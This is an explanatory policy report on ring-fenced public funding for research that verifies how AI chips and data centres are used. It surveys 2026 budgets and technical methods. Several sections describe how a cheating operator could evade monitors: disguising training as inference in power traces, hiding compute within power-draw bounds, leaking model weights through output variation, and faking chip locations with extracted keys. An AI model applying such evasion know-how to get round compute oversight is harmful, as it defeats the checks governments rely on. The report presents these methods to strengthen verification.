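# Ring-fenced public funding for independent research on verifying AI compute

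## What verification of AI compute is and what a ring-fenced research budget is

Suppose two states agree to declare to each other every AI training run that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Neither can yet check whether the other's declarations are accurate and complete. Verification of AI compute means developing such checks and carrying them out, and much of the equipment for it exists only in papers and prototypes. A government that wants working equipment has to pay someone to invent it, and a ring-fenced research budget is money it sets aside only for that purpose.

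The agreement is hypothetical, but California already uses the same number, 10^26 operations, as the threshold above which an AI developer takes on legal duties, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (2025). Talks between the United States and China are at a more modest stage. In September 2026 the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Notifying a rival of an incident is much easier than proving to it how one's data centres have been used.

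AI compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that hold them. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. In verification, one party, the verifier, checks the compute of another, the prover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from computer security. Its prover can be a company or a government, and its verifier can be a government body or a third party. In the case of the two lists, each state is both prover and verifier.

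Verification means checking that a party is keeping a declared rule on AI compute, by means that party cannot easily falsify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the word more broadly, for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, including satellite imagery and intelligence operations that need no cooperation from the state being checked. That definition is reasonable for a study of treaties but too broad for the purpose clause of a research budget, because an intelligence agency could argue that most of its work qualified. Verification also does not include enforcement. Baker and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear rules and refers apparent breaches to states for action, mainly through the UN Security Council.

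A state could cheat on its list by describing a declared run falsely, training an undeclared model in a declared data centre, or keeping a data centre off the list entirely. Baker and colleagues add the case of a developer who declares honestly but breaks a rule anyway, which matters less when the only rule is to declare. A sensible cheat would pick the route the verifier watches least, so the arrangement detects violations only about as well as its weakest check. Individual inventions tend to cover only some of these routes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes that the verifier record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work matches the record. This could help detect false descriptions and undeclared work at a known site, but not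 work at a site that nobody has found.

### How large a 10^26 run is

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written for the EU's AI Act, come with an annex on estimating training compute. For a large language model of the common dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission gives the approximation

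C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

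A verifier cannot see parameters or tokens from outside, but it may be able to see chips. The annex's other formula counts those:

C = N × L × H × U

with N chips running for L seconds at a peak speed of H FLOP per second, of which the run achieves a fraction U. The Commission takes the peak of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion FLOP per second. Real runs fall well short of the peak. At about 40% of it, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

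That many chips need a large building, a heavy electricity supply and a lot of cooling. Data centres are recognisable from above mostly by their cooling equipment. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The 100-day run would draw nearly three times that much power.

This helps the verifier only a little. The same run on 10,000 chips takes about 290 days and is at the edge of reliable detection. A state could also spread the chips over several smaller sites, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across sites will become possible with little loss of efficiency. A run on 29,000 chips would use only about one in 700 of the world's frontier AI chips, based on a count of 20.2 million cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group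 that tracks trends in AI, had located the buildings that house 15% of those chips. They looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. They also traced 15.7 million chips to an owning company, but ownership doesn't show where a chip is or what it is being used for.

The number of declarations, at least, looks manageable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The dataset leaves out models that developers have not made public, which would worry a verifier most.

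Two honest states could also disagree about whether a training run crosses the threshold. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards, but not failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. It accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^26 in good faith may be above the threshold. California's law directs state officials, when they review its definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them. An agreement between rival states would need definitions that outsiders can verify from the start.

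### Research on verification and the programmes that resemble it

Verification research invents, builds or attacks methods of verification before anyone relies on them. One example is prototyping a tamper-evident monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters that engineers could fit to existing chips, which would report energy use remotely and attest that nobody had interfered with them. To find out whether such a meter can be trusted, one team has to build and seal it, and a red team (a group whose job is to defeat the method) has to try to open the case or feed the meter false readings. The research is useful even if the red team succeeds, because it exposes a weakness before anyone relies on the meter.

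An operational programme uses existing methods now, for example to enforce chip export rules, test models or collect intelligence. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes a planned US rule under which exporters may need licences for chips that go to foreign data centres able to serve companies from China or other restricted countries. Exporters and operators would have to verify who owns and controls their customers. Although this is also called verification, it consists of checking company records and sales, and an office can start on it as soon as the rule takes effect. The rule would also apply at a smaller scale, starting at roughly 750 H100s, which at the speed used above would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

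The two activities compete for the same people, since engineers who understand AI hardware are useful to both, but the results of research are harder to promise in advance. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN board found that experts disagreed much more widely about verification hardware built into chips. Optimists thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. An official who has to choose between a licensing office with a backlog and a research project that may be impossible will usually, and rationally, fund the office year after year.

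Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews fairly ready to use, though of uncertain effectiveness, and regard the technical layers as probably easy to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. The technical layers would let data centres keep computing while under inspection. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and better monitoring as a way to avoid it.

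### Four tests for a ring fence

A ring-fenced budget is money reserved for a stated purpose, which its holders cannot spend on anything else without a formal, visible decision. In practice, a budget must pass four tests to count as ring-fenced.

- **Stated purpose.** The document that grants the money names verification research as its use, precisely enough for an outsider to point at a purchase and say that it does not qualify.
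- **Separate account.** The money has its own line in the accounts, and spending from it does not mix with other spending.
- **Formal barrier to transfer.** Moving the money elsewhere takes a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it, and people outside the programme can see that decision.
- **Public reporting.** The funder regularly publishes what went in, what the researchers spent and what, if anything, left.

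A verification team funded from the general budget of a government AI institute is the awkward case. It is also likely, since Baker and colleagues list such institutes first among possible funders of the research, ahead of philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the institute receives 100 million a year and in its internal plan allocates 5 million of that to a team of twelve who build monitors and try to break them.

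The team has a clear purpose, but the legislature granted its money for AI safety in general, which covers model testing just as well. The team may have a separate cost code, which partly meets the account test because managers can see the spending, though the funds still belong to the institute. The arrangement plainly fails the transfer test. If an important new model arrives and the institute has three weeks to test it, the director can reassign the team that afternoon without breaking any rule or telling anyone outside. The published accounts will not show the change because they give only a single total for the institute.

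So the institute is doing verification research, possibly very good research, without a ring-fenced budget for it. Publishing a breakdown by team would fix the reporting, but the budget would still fail the transfer test, because readers would learn of the move a year later and nobody would have had to justify it at the time. The 5 million could also stay where it is while the twelve engineers spend half their time testing models, so a separate account has to record staff time as well as purchases.

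Ring-fencing takes discretion from a director who may know best how to spend the money, and it could keep money going to hardware monitors after evidence suggests they don't work. To reduce the second risk, the budget can cover verification research as a whole, which leaves researchers free to abandon a method that fails. A government can still take the money for an emergency, but it has to do so openly. An ordinary team budget may be enough for a first year of scoping work. The case for ring-fencing is stronger once the work involves hardware that takes several years to design, build and test against attacks, because diverting one year's funding can waste the work of earlier years.

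### Independence, and from whom

Research independence means that researchers can choose their methods, reach unwelcome results and publish them without the funder's consent. Ring-fencing a budget does not provide this independence, because a ministry can protect all of a programme's funding and still have the power to block its papers.

The research also needs to be independent of AI companies and chip makers, which have an interest in the findings. Several proposed methods rely on security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues name Nvidia, Huawei and Google among the firms that have built or announced versions of one such feature, and they see reasons to expect that attackers could break the current versions. Researchers who depend on a manufacturer for money or hardware would find it uncomfortable to publish that result.

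The ministry funding the research may want a success to announce before a summit, or it may want to keep a weakness secret because its own intelligence service could use it.

It is harder to make the research independent of any one state in the agreement, because the state that pays for it will often be one of the two that have to trust the result. If one state designs the monitor alone, the other has good reason to suspect a backdoor. The UN board concluded that being confident there are no such backdoors would require multilateral audits of both hardware and software.

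A programme can easily have one of these freedoms and lack the others. A university group that buys its own chips and accepts no company money is independent of industry, but not of government if its grant lets the ministry block publication. A national laboratory might have its own hardware and a legal right to publish against the minister's wishes, yet employ only people with one country's security clearance. However good its work, the rival state would still want to take the monitor apart. An institute that both states staff and fund equally would largely solve that problem, and neither government would control it. But if it borrowed its test chips from a manufacturer, the loan contract could still let the company delay any report of a flaw, which would be the institute's most important kind of finding.

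## What is being spent on this research at the end of 2026

A search of government announcements up to early December 2026 found no public budget reserved for research on verifying AI compute. The search covered Britain's 2025 Spending Review and October 2026 Budget, reports on the Australian and Canadian AI safety institutes, New York State's new testing programme and a December White House statement on AI oversight. It did not cover DARPA's budget, the US defence authorisation bill or the US-China dialogue, so there could be reserved public funding in any of those. It also could not rule out secret programmes.

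Governments fund related work, mostly testing AI models and studying how to make them behave as intended. Some of this money could probably go to verification research, but none of it is reserved for that purpose.

The table below gives the main sums. Most of the British ones come from the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a January progress report, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release issued four days before the Budget. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the sum for the Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The remaining figures are second-hand. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the settlement for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in Britain. The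 Australian sum comes from *AI needs trust*, an article published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, and the Canadian grant comes from BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

| Body | Sum | Period | Stated purpose | Reserved for verifying compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Spending Review 2025 (day-to-day budgets run to 2028-29) | Testing frontier models, foundational safety, societal resilience | No |
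| UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 addition | £120 million | None given | Testing and research on AI capabilities and risks, technical standards | No |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Launched July 2025, no end date given | Research on making AI behave as designed | No |
| ARIA (UK), which runs Safeguarded AI | At least £1 billion for the whole agency | Spending Review 2025 | Scientific and technological breakthroughs | No such line known |
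| Centre for AI Measurement (UK) | £10.5 million reported | Not established | Standards for testing, verification and validation | No |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund (UK) | £11 million | First round due in spring 2026 | New methods of AI assurance | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Not established | Not established | Testing and standards for AI models | Not established |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$1 million to the Alignment Project; whole budget not established | Not established | Research on safe and reliable AI | No, as far as this grant goes |
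| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | Advice and joint safety evaluations | No explicit verification mandate |
| European Union | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| China | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" means that the amount is unknown, not that it is zero. Adding up the rows could count some money twice, because AISI runs the Alignment Project and may pay for part of it out of its own budget.

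### Britain

AISI has far more money than any other possible host for this research in the table. Reid's (2026) Bloomberg report, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced AI models. (The article prints the British sums in euros by mistake.) AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its £240 million is part of the £2 billion the department received to carry out the action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

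The annual amount is unclear. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and their capital budgets until 2029-30. If AISI spread the £240 million evenly over three years, it would have £80 million a year. The Treasury's release gives no period for the £120 million, although in the same package the Treasury promised the new AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". Spent in one year, the £120 million would more than double that annual AISI budget, but spread over five years it would add less than a third.

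The description of the £120 million includes research on AI risks and the development of technical standards, and either could plausibly cover verification research such as work on a monitor for AI chips. AISI's managers could therefore start a verification team without asking the Treasury for anything, but they could close it just as easily because the money is not ring-fenced. As of August 2026, AISI seems to have had no such team. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton urged AISI to set one up and suggested that it begin by reviewing a pilot project that his own company is building. He wrote that a joint paper on such a pilot would be the first public paper on these verification schemes with any government collaborator.

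AISI is under pressure to do more testing. The government announced the extra money on 24 October, two days after governments and companies had shut down websites to protect themselves. AI models had just found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, links the funding to fears about these flaws and to security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. AISI had already tested 30 frontier models by January, with just over 100 technical staff. A minister who has granted £120 million in these circumstances will expect it to test more.

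techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade body, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn package. Its four items are £165 million for biosecurity, the £120 million for AISI, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for cyber vulnerabilities. They add up to exactly £415 million, which leaves no room in that total for an unlisted verification programme of any size. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, which is operational work in the sense used here.

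Several smaller British programmes come closer to the subject. The nearest is a research programme on secure AI computing systems, which AISI set up with its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its engineers will probably work on some of the same problems as verification researchers, such as how to stop someone with physical access from tampering with a machine. But the government wants secure systems to keep Britain's data safe from outsiders, and a verifier is an outsider who needs to learn something about what the machine did. A system that protected data perfectly could therefore make verification harder. The action plan gives no sum for the programme.

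The description of the Centre for AI Measurement, at the National Physical Laboratory, includes "testing, verification and validation", a standard engineering phrase for checking that a product meets its specification and does what its users need. That does not make the centre a programme for verifying treaty compliance, because a supplier who wants its product checked normally cooperates, while a prover under a treaty may be trying to cheat. The laboratory's measurement skills would still be useful for establishing, for example, how accurately a power meter can detect a training run. The action plan names the centre but does not state its funding, so the reported £10.5 million is less certain than the other British figures.

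Two funds could in principle buy verification equipment. The AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports research, pilots and prototypes, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), but its purpose is to help build a commercial market for assurance, meaning independent checks that give customers confidence in AI products. The state's R&D procurement scheme, run by its Sovereign AI unit, will buy solutions to problems in health care and in AI security and assurance. HM Treasury put the scheme's new money at £60 million before the Budget, and techUK put it at £80 million afterwards. A firm with a working monitor might win a contract from either fund if it could show that somebody wants to buy the monitor, which would be difficult for equipment meant for a treaty that doesn't yet exist.

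The Alignment Project funds research on the behaviour of AI models. A successful project might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but a rival state would learn nothing from it about how many chips trained that model or where they were. The UK Government launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million and had raised the total to over £27 million by February 2026, for about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. This shows that AISI can run a grant programme and attract foreign and private contributors. However, OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the money, which would be a conflict of interest if the fund supported research on checking OpenAI's data centres.

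ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Milton suggests that ARIA and AISI could set up a joint fund for verification, which implies that he sees the programme as a possible partner rather than as already covering the field. The £1 billion in the table is for all of ARIA's work, so it does not indicate a budget for this topic.

### Other governments

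Australia's AI institute has about A$7.5 million a year for all its work. The Lowy Institute article notes that the country already has a body with expertise in verification, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which oversees Australia's obligations under nuclear and chemical agreements and researches new verification techniques with universities and national laboratories. Its remit does not include AI, and the AI institute's remit does not explicitly include verification. The article proposes a dedicated programme to join the two, so its author evidently knew of none in September 2026.

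The Canadian AI Safety Institute's C$1 million is a contribution to Britain's Alignment Project, paid through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, so it has the same limited relevance. The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

New York's programme is a state initiative with no federal involvement. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November 2026 so that independent researchers could check the work of AI companies. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. That sum is for the partnership's computers and is not the research centre's budget. Paying independent academics to check companies' work on publicly backed hardware would suit verification research well. For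 now, the researchers will test models, and they can study only what the companies disclose.

### Private donors and the size of the field

Philanthropic donors committed $4.1 million in 2024 to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In these designs, a secure device next to or inside an AI chip checks that the chip's use follows agreed rules, which the parties can update without replacing the hardware. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, invited proposals for hardware of this kind and expected to give between $2 million and $10 million. We found no list of awards, so the actual amount could be lower or higher.

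These sums are small, but the whole field is small too. Milton estimates that funders have spent less than £15 million in total on technical research into AI verification for international coordination, and thinks the figure could be as low as £5-10 million. He counts fewer than a dozen projects worldwide and about 15 full-time engineers. Fewer than three of the projects have more than five full-time staff.

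The two philanthropic sums give a rough check on his estimate. At the autumn's exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, $4.1 million is about £3.1 million, and the Longview range is about £1.5 million to £7.5 million. Together they come to £4.6 million to £10.5 million, almost the same as Milton's lower guess. The match could easily be a coincidence, because researchers may not have spent all of their grants yet, Milton may have left out some hardware projects, and companies may have paid for others. But if he is roughly right, donors could account for most of the money, which would leave little room for a large public programme that he had missed.

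Milton runs Amodo, a research company in Sheffield that builds AI verification equipment, and he acknowledges that he is promoting his own business. A low estimate makes his proposal more attractive, because he argues that a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in the lead. But someone who works in a field of a dozen projects probably knows most of them. Even if actual spending were three times his upper figure, it would be £45 million, an eighth of what the British government has promised AISI in its two settlements, and the main conclusion would still hold.

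The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the field at "barely 50 people", more than three times Milton's count. The difference may be one of definition, because Milton counts full-time engineers. The Institute's figure could include lawyers and policy researchers who write about how an agreement would work, and academics who spend a day a week on the subject. It could also include other work, such as tracking chips for export control, which Milton's focus on international coordination would exclude. If there are eleven projects, fifteen engineers would mean one or two per project, and fifty people would mean four or five. Both are compatible with Milton's remark that hardly any project has more than five full-time staff.

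The spending estimate also makes it unlikely that there have been fifty full-time researchers for long. At an illustrative £200,000 a year per engineer, including equipment and overheads, £15 million would pay for fifteen engineers for five years, or fifty for eighteen months. Either most of the fifty joined recently, or many of them are paid from other sources, such as a university post.

A government that wants to enter the field should probably plan around the smaller number. At the same assumed cost, £10 million would pay for ten engineers for five years, increasing the full-time engineering workforce by two thirds. A sum the size of AISI's October increase would pay for 120, eight times as many as Milton can find. Most of these engineers would have to come from chip companies, security firms and AI laboratories and then learn the subject, so a very large first-year budget would be hard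 to spend well.

### Who asked for more in 2026

The most prominent request came on 28 July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Milton reports more than 1,000 signatories in one place and more than 1,300 AI laboratory employees in another, perhaps because people kept signing. The sentence with the request does not specify an amount or an agency. The request also goes beyond verifying compute, since governance tools could include treaty drafting or a new international body.

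Milton quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying at the World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower progress. Hassabis thought that slowing down would need coordination, and Amodei argued that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical rivals would be very hard to reach. If lack of trust is the main obstacle, verification research is a cheap way to find out whether that mistrust can be reduced, but it would not help much if governments don't want to slow down.

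That second possibility is serious in Washington. In September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that President Trump supported continued development and insisted that the United States could not let China take the lead. The article, which comes from a Russian state outlet and quotes a White House statement, also describes the administration's meeting with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia on 3 December. The companies promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. They also promised that by the end of December they would hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models.

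None of the commitments Sputnik reports involves public research money. The auditors will check the companies' models on the companies' behalf, which could improve safety within the United States but gives China no way to confirm what an American data centre is doing. An auditor who finds existing methods inadequate might create some demand for better ones. Still, more than four months after the letter, the White House had publicly responded to related worries with company self-regulation rather than the international research effort the signatories wanted.

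In Britain, the trade body and the verification company asked for different things. techUK asked in its Budget submission for more money for AISI in general, and it welcomed the £120 million as a win. In an August article, Milton asked AISI for a verification team, early grants to outside groups, and joint experiments with companies and other governments. The Treasury's announcement mentions none of these three, but AISI could still do them all with its new money. Milton's recommended first step, reviewing an existing pilot, would take staff time but no grants.

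Developers also need to know what to build. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the company Amodo, lists several claims that a data centre's owner might have to prove: that its chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some tools would help with several of these claims, and others with only one. Amodo says it needs guidance from AI companies and governments on which claims matter most.

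## Choosing the research problems and costing them

"Verify training compute" is too broad to fund. A call for proposals in those words would draw bids from satellite analysts, chip designers and cryptographers, and the programme manager would have no way to compare them. It is easier to start from a claim that a prover might make. Baker and colleagues pair each of the four kinds of violation described earlier with such a claim, for example that there are no hidden data centres.

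A claim becomes a fundable problem once it specifies a level of access, an opponent and numerical targets. For example, the claim might be that a data centre only does inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. The fundable problem might then be to detect, within 24 hours, a training run that occupies a quarter of a 64-chip cluster, using a sealed meter on the power cable and no access to the operator's software. The method would have to detect the run with 95% probability and raise at most one false alarm a month, after a red team has had three months to look for ways round the meter. These numbers are invented, and early results would probably change them, but a problem this specific would allow one team to estimate the cost of the work and another to show that the proposed solution had failed.

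### Finding undeclared data centres

A verifier can support the claim that no hidden data centres exist by combining satellite images with electricity, building-permit and sales records. The 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection comes from a single image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It found every larger data centre in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four small sites, the result is suggestive at best, but it fits what engineers know about cooling, since a site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A set of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

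At the chip speed assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so sites of this size matter mainly if a state links dozens of them.

Nobody has established the smallest site that a determined search could find, or how much concealment would help the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if their owners try to hide them. They consider finding hidden sites the weakest part of verification, but warn that research money might achieve more elsewhere because progress here could be harder. Intelligence agencies also hold much of the best imagery and are unlikely to share it with a civilian programme.

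*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's rough location by timing its responses to servers at known places. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Testing how well chips protect such keys is a much better-defined research problem than finding hidden data centres.

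### Security features on the chip

Some AI chips can already refuse to start with unapproved software, or isolate a program and issue a signed statement of what is running. In principle, these features could support the claim that a specific chip ran specific code on specific data. Companies sell these features because customers want protection from hackers. A prover in a treaty is a harder opponent than a hacker because it has the chip in its own building and may have a national laboratory to take it apart.

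The missing pieces that Baker and colleagues list include a way to check that a scanned chip matches its published design, and security hardware whose design outsiders can inspect. Chip makers would then have to adopt that hardware, which no research grant can make them do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey of checks on chip manufacturing that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after the chip ships, either. A small public programme would therefore probably do better to attack existing features and publish the results than to design a new chip.

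An alternative is to retrofit existing chips with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. A tamper-detecting case would disable the chip if anyone opened it.

### Separate monitoring devices

A network tap records data passing along a cable. If taps cover every cable out of a data centre, they can support the claim that nothing left except the results of declared work. *Fingerprinting* addresses the risk of backdoors with a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that both sides get a copy of whatever the device sends. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before learning the other's, and the device combines the two.

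The design has not yet had a full hardware test, and it has a known leak. An AI model's ordinary answers can carry hidden information, because a verifier who re-runs the model has to tolerate small differences in the output. *Fingerprinting* puts the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is roughly 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the prover controls every answer. Making models reproduce their answers exactly would fix the leak and also help with re-running, so it is a good candidate for early funding.

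Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder device that limits traffic. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal connections, but its link to the outside would be just fast enough for text answers and too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though inspectors would have to watch the cables. Developers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so somebody would have to regularly measure how slow the link needs to be.

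### Telling training from other work by its power use

Research on power use moved quickly in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate disguise. By the end of November, researchers had published numbers on both.

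For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available AI models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not learned from. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, which does not happen in inference. The probe took ten million readings a second, but cutting that by a factor of 256 made little difference, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

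Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings of training disguised as inference, as a cheating operator might. They used four disguises, and tested the classifier on each after it had learned only from the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised that figure to at least 98%. They added the rule for that disguise, so the improvement is little evidence of how the detector would do against a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a run takes more than three times as long, which gives other checks more time to find it.

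An accuracy of 97% is still far too low for a usable monitor. A day has 17,280 five-second periods, so a 3% error rate would give the verifier about 500 wrong answers per chip per day.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method on an H200, recording continuously for 23.4 hours in total. His detector learned only from recordings of declared work (inference and idling), with no examples of training or of disguises, and flagged anything that looked different. He hid bursts of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, among the declared inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within 3 seconds.

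It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would need a way to combine readings before sending anyone to investigate. The true rate could be very different, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no alarms in that half hour, but it was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour while the chip is busy.

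The detector's failures are the most useful result for someone choosing research problems. When Kimpson gave it one kind of faulty reference recording, it missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on declared work. Training mixed into the reference could also make it fail without warning. This is a serious weakness because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes the reference. Kimpson compares it to a problem in nuclear arms control, where inspectors who check warheads against a template first have to establish that the template is a real warhead. The question of how two parties who distrust each other can make a reference recording that both accept would be an excellent subject for a grant.

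Both experiments used one chip at a time, hosted by Milton's company, Amodo. Kimpson's AI model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An independent team should repeat the work on other chips and on several chips at once, which would be cheap.

A real verifier might only be able to meter the power supply to the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Using two meter readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, the best hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of runs. In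 small training experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. However, all the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. A trial at a real data centre with hundreds of chips still needs to be done.

### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Detecting training is a different problem from limiting the total amount of hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out a limit from the total energy that a machine uses. In simplified notation:

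H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here H is the number of hidden operations and D is the number of declared ones. An honest declared operation may use between r_min and r_max of energy, and the verifier doesn't know exactly how much. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for cooling and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The numerator is therefore the energy that a cheat could use for hidden operations while its total still looked honest. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

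Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case in which hidden work reached 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise number format that the chip processes faster. This is a pessimistic bound, but the researchers also built a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. With several more restrictions, including that the declared work can be re-run, they lowered the bound to 0.059.

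Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. 100,000 H100s running at peak speed could do about 3.1 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the same fraction applied to them, 1.8 × 10^26 operations could be hidden, enough for nearly two runs at the threshold. A programme that funded only power meters would leave this gap open.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Re-running parts of the work tests whether the operator described it truthfully. The operator divides its work into segments, stores the inputs, code and results of each, and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of every record. Later the verifier picks some segments at random and repeats them on a separate computer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a customer who pays a company to adapt an AI model can ask for chosen parts of the calculation to be repeated inside secure hardware.

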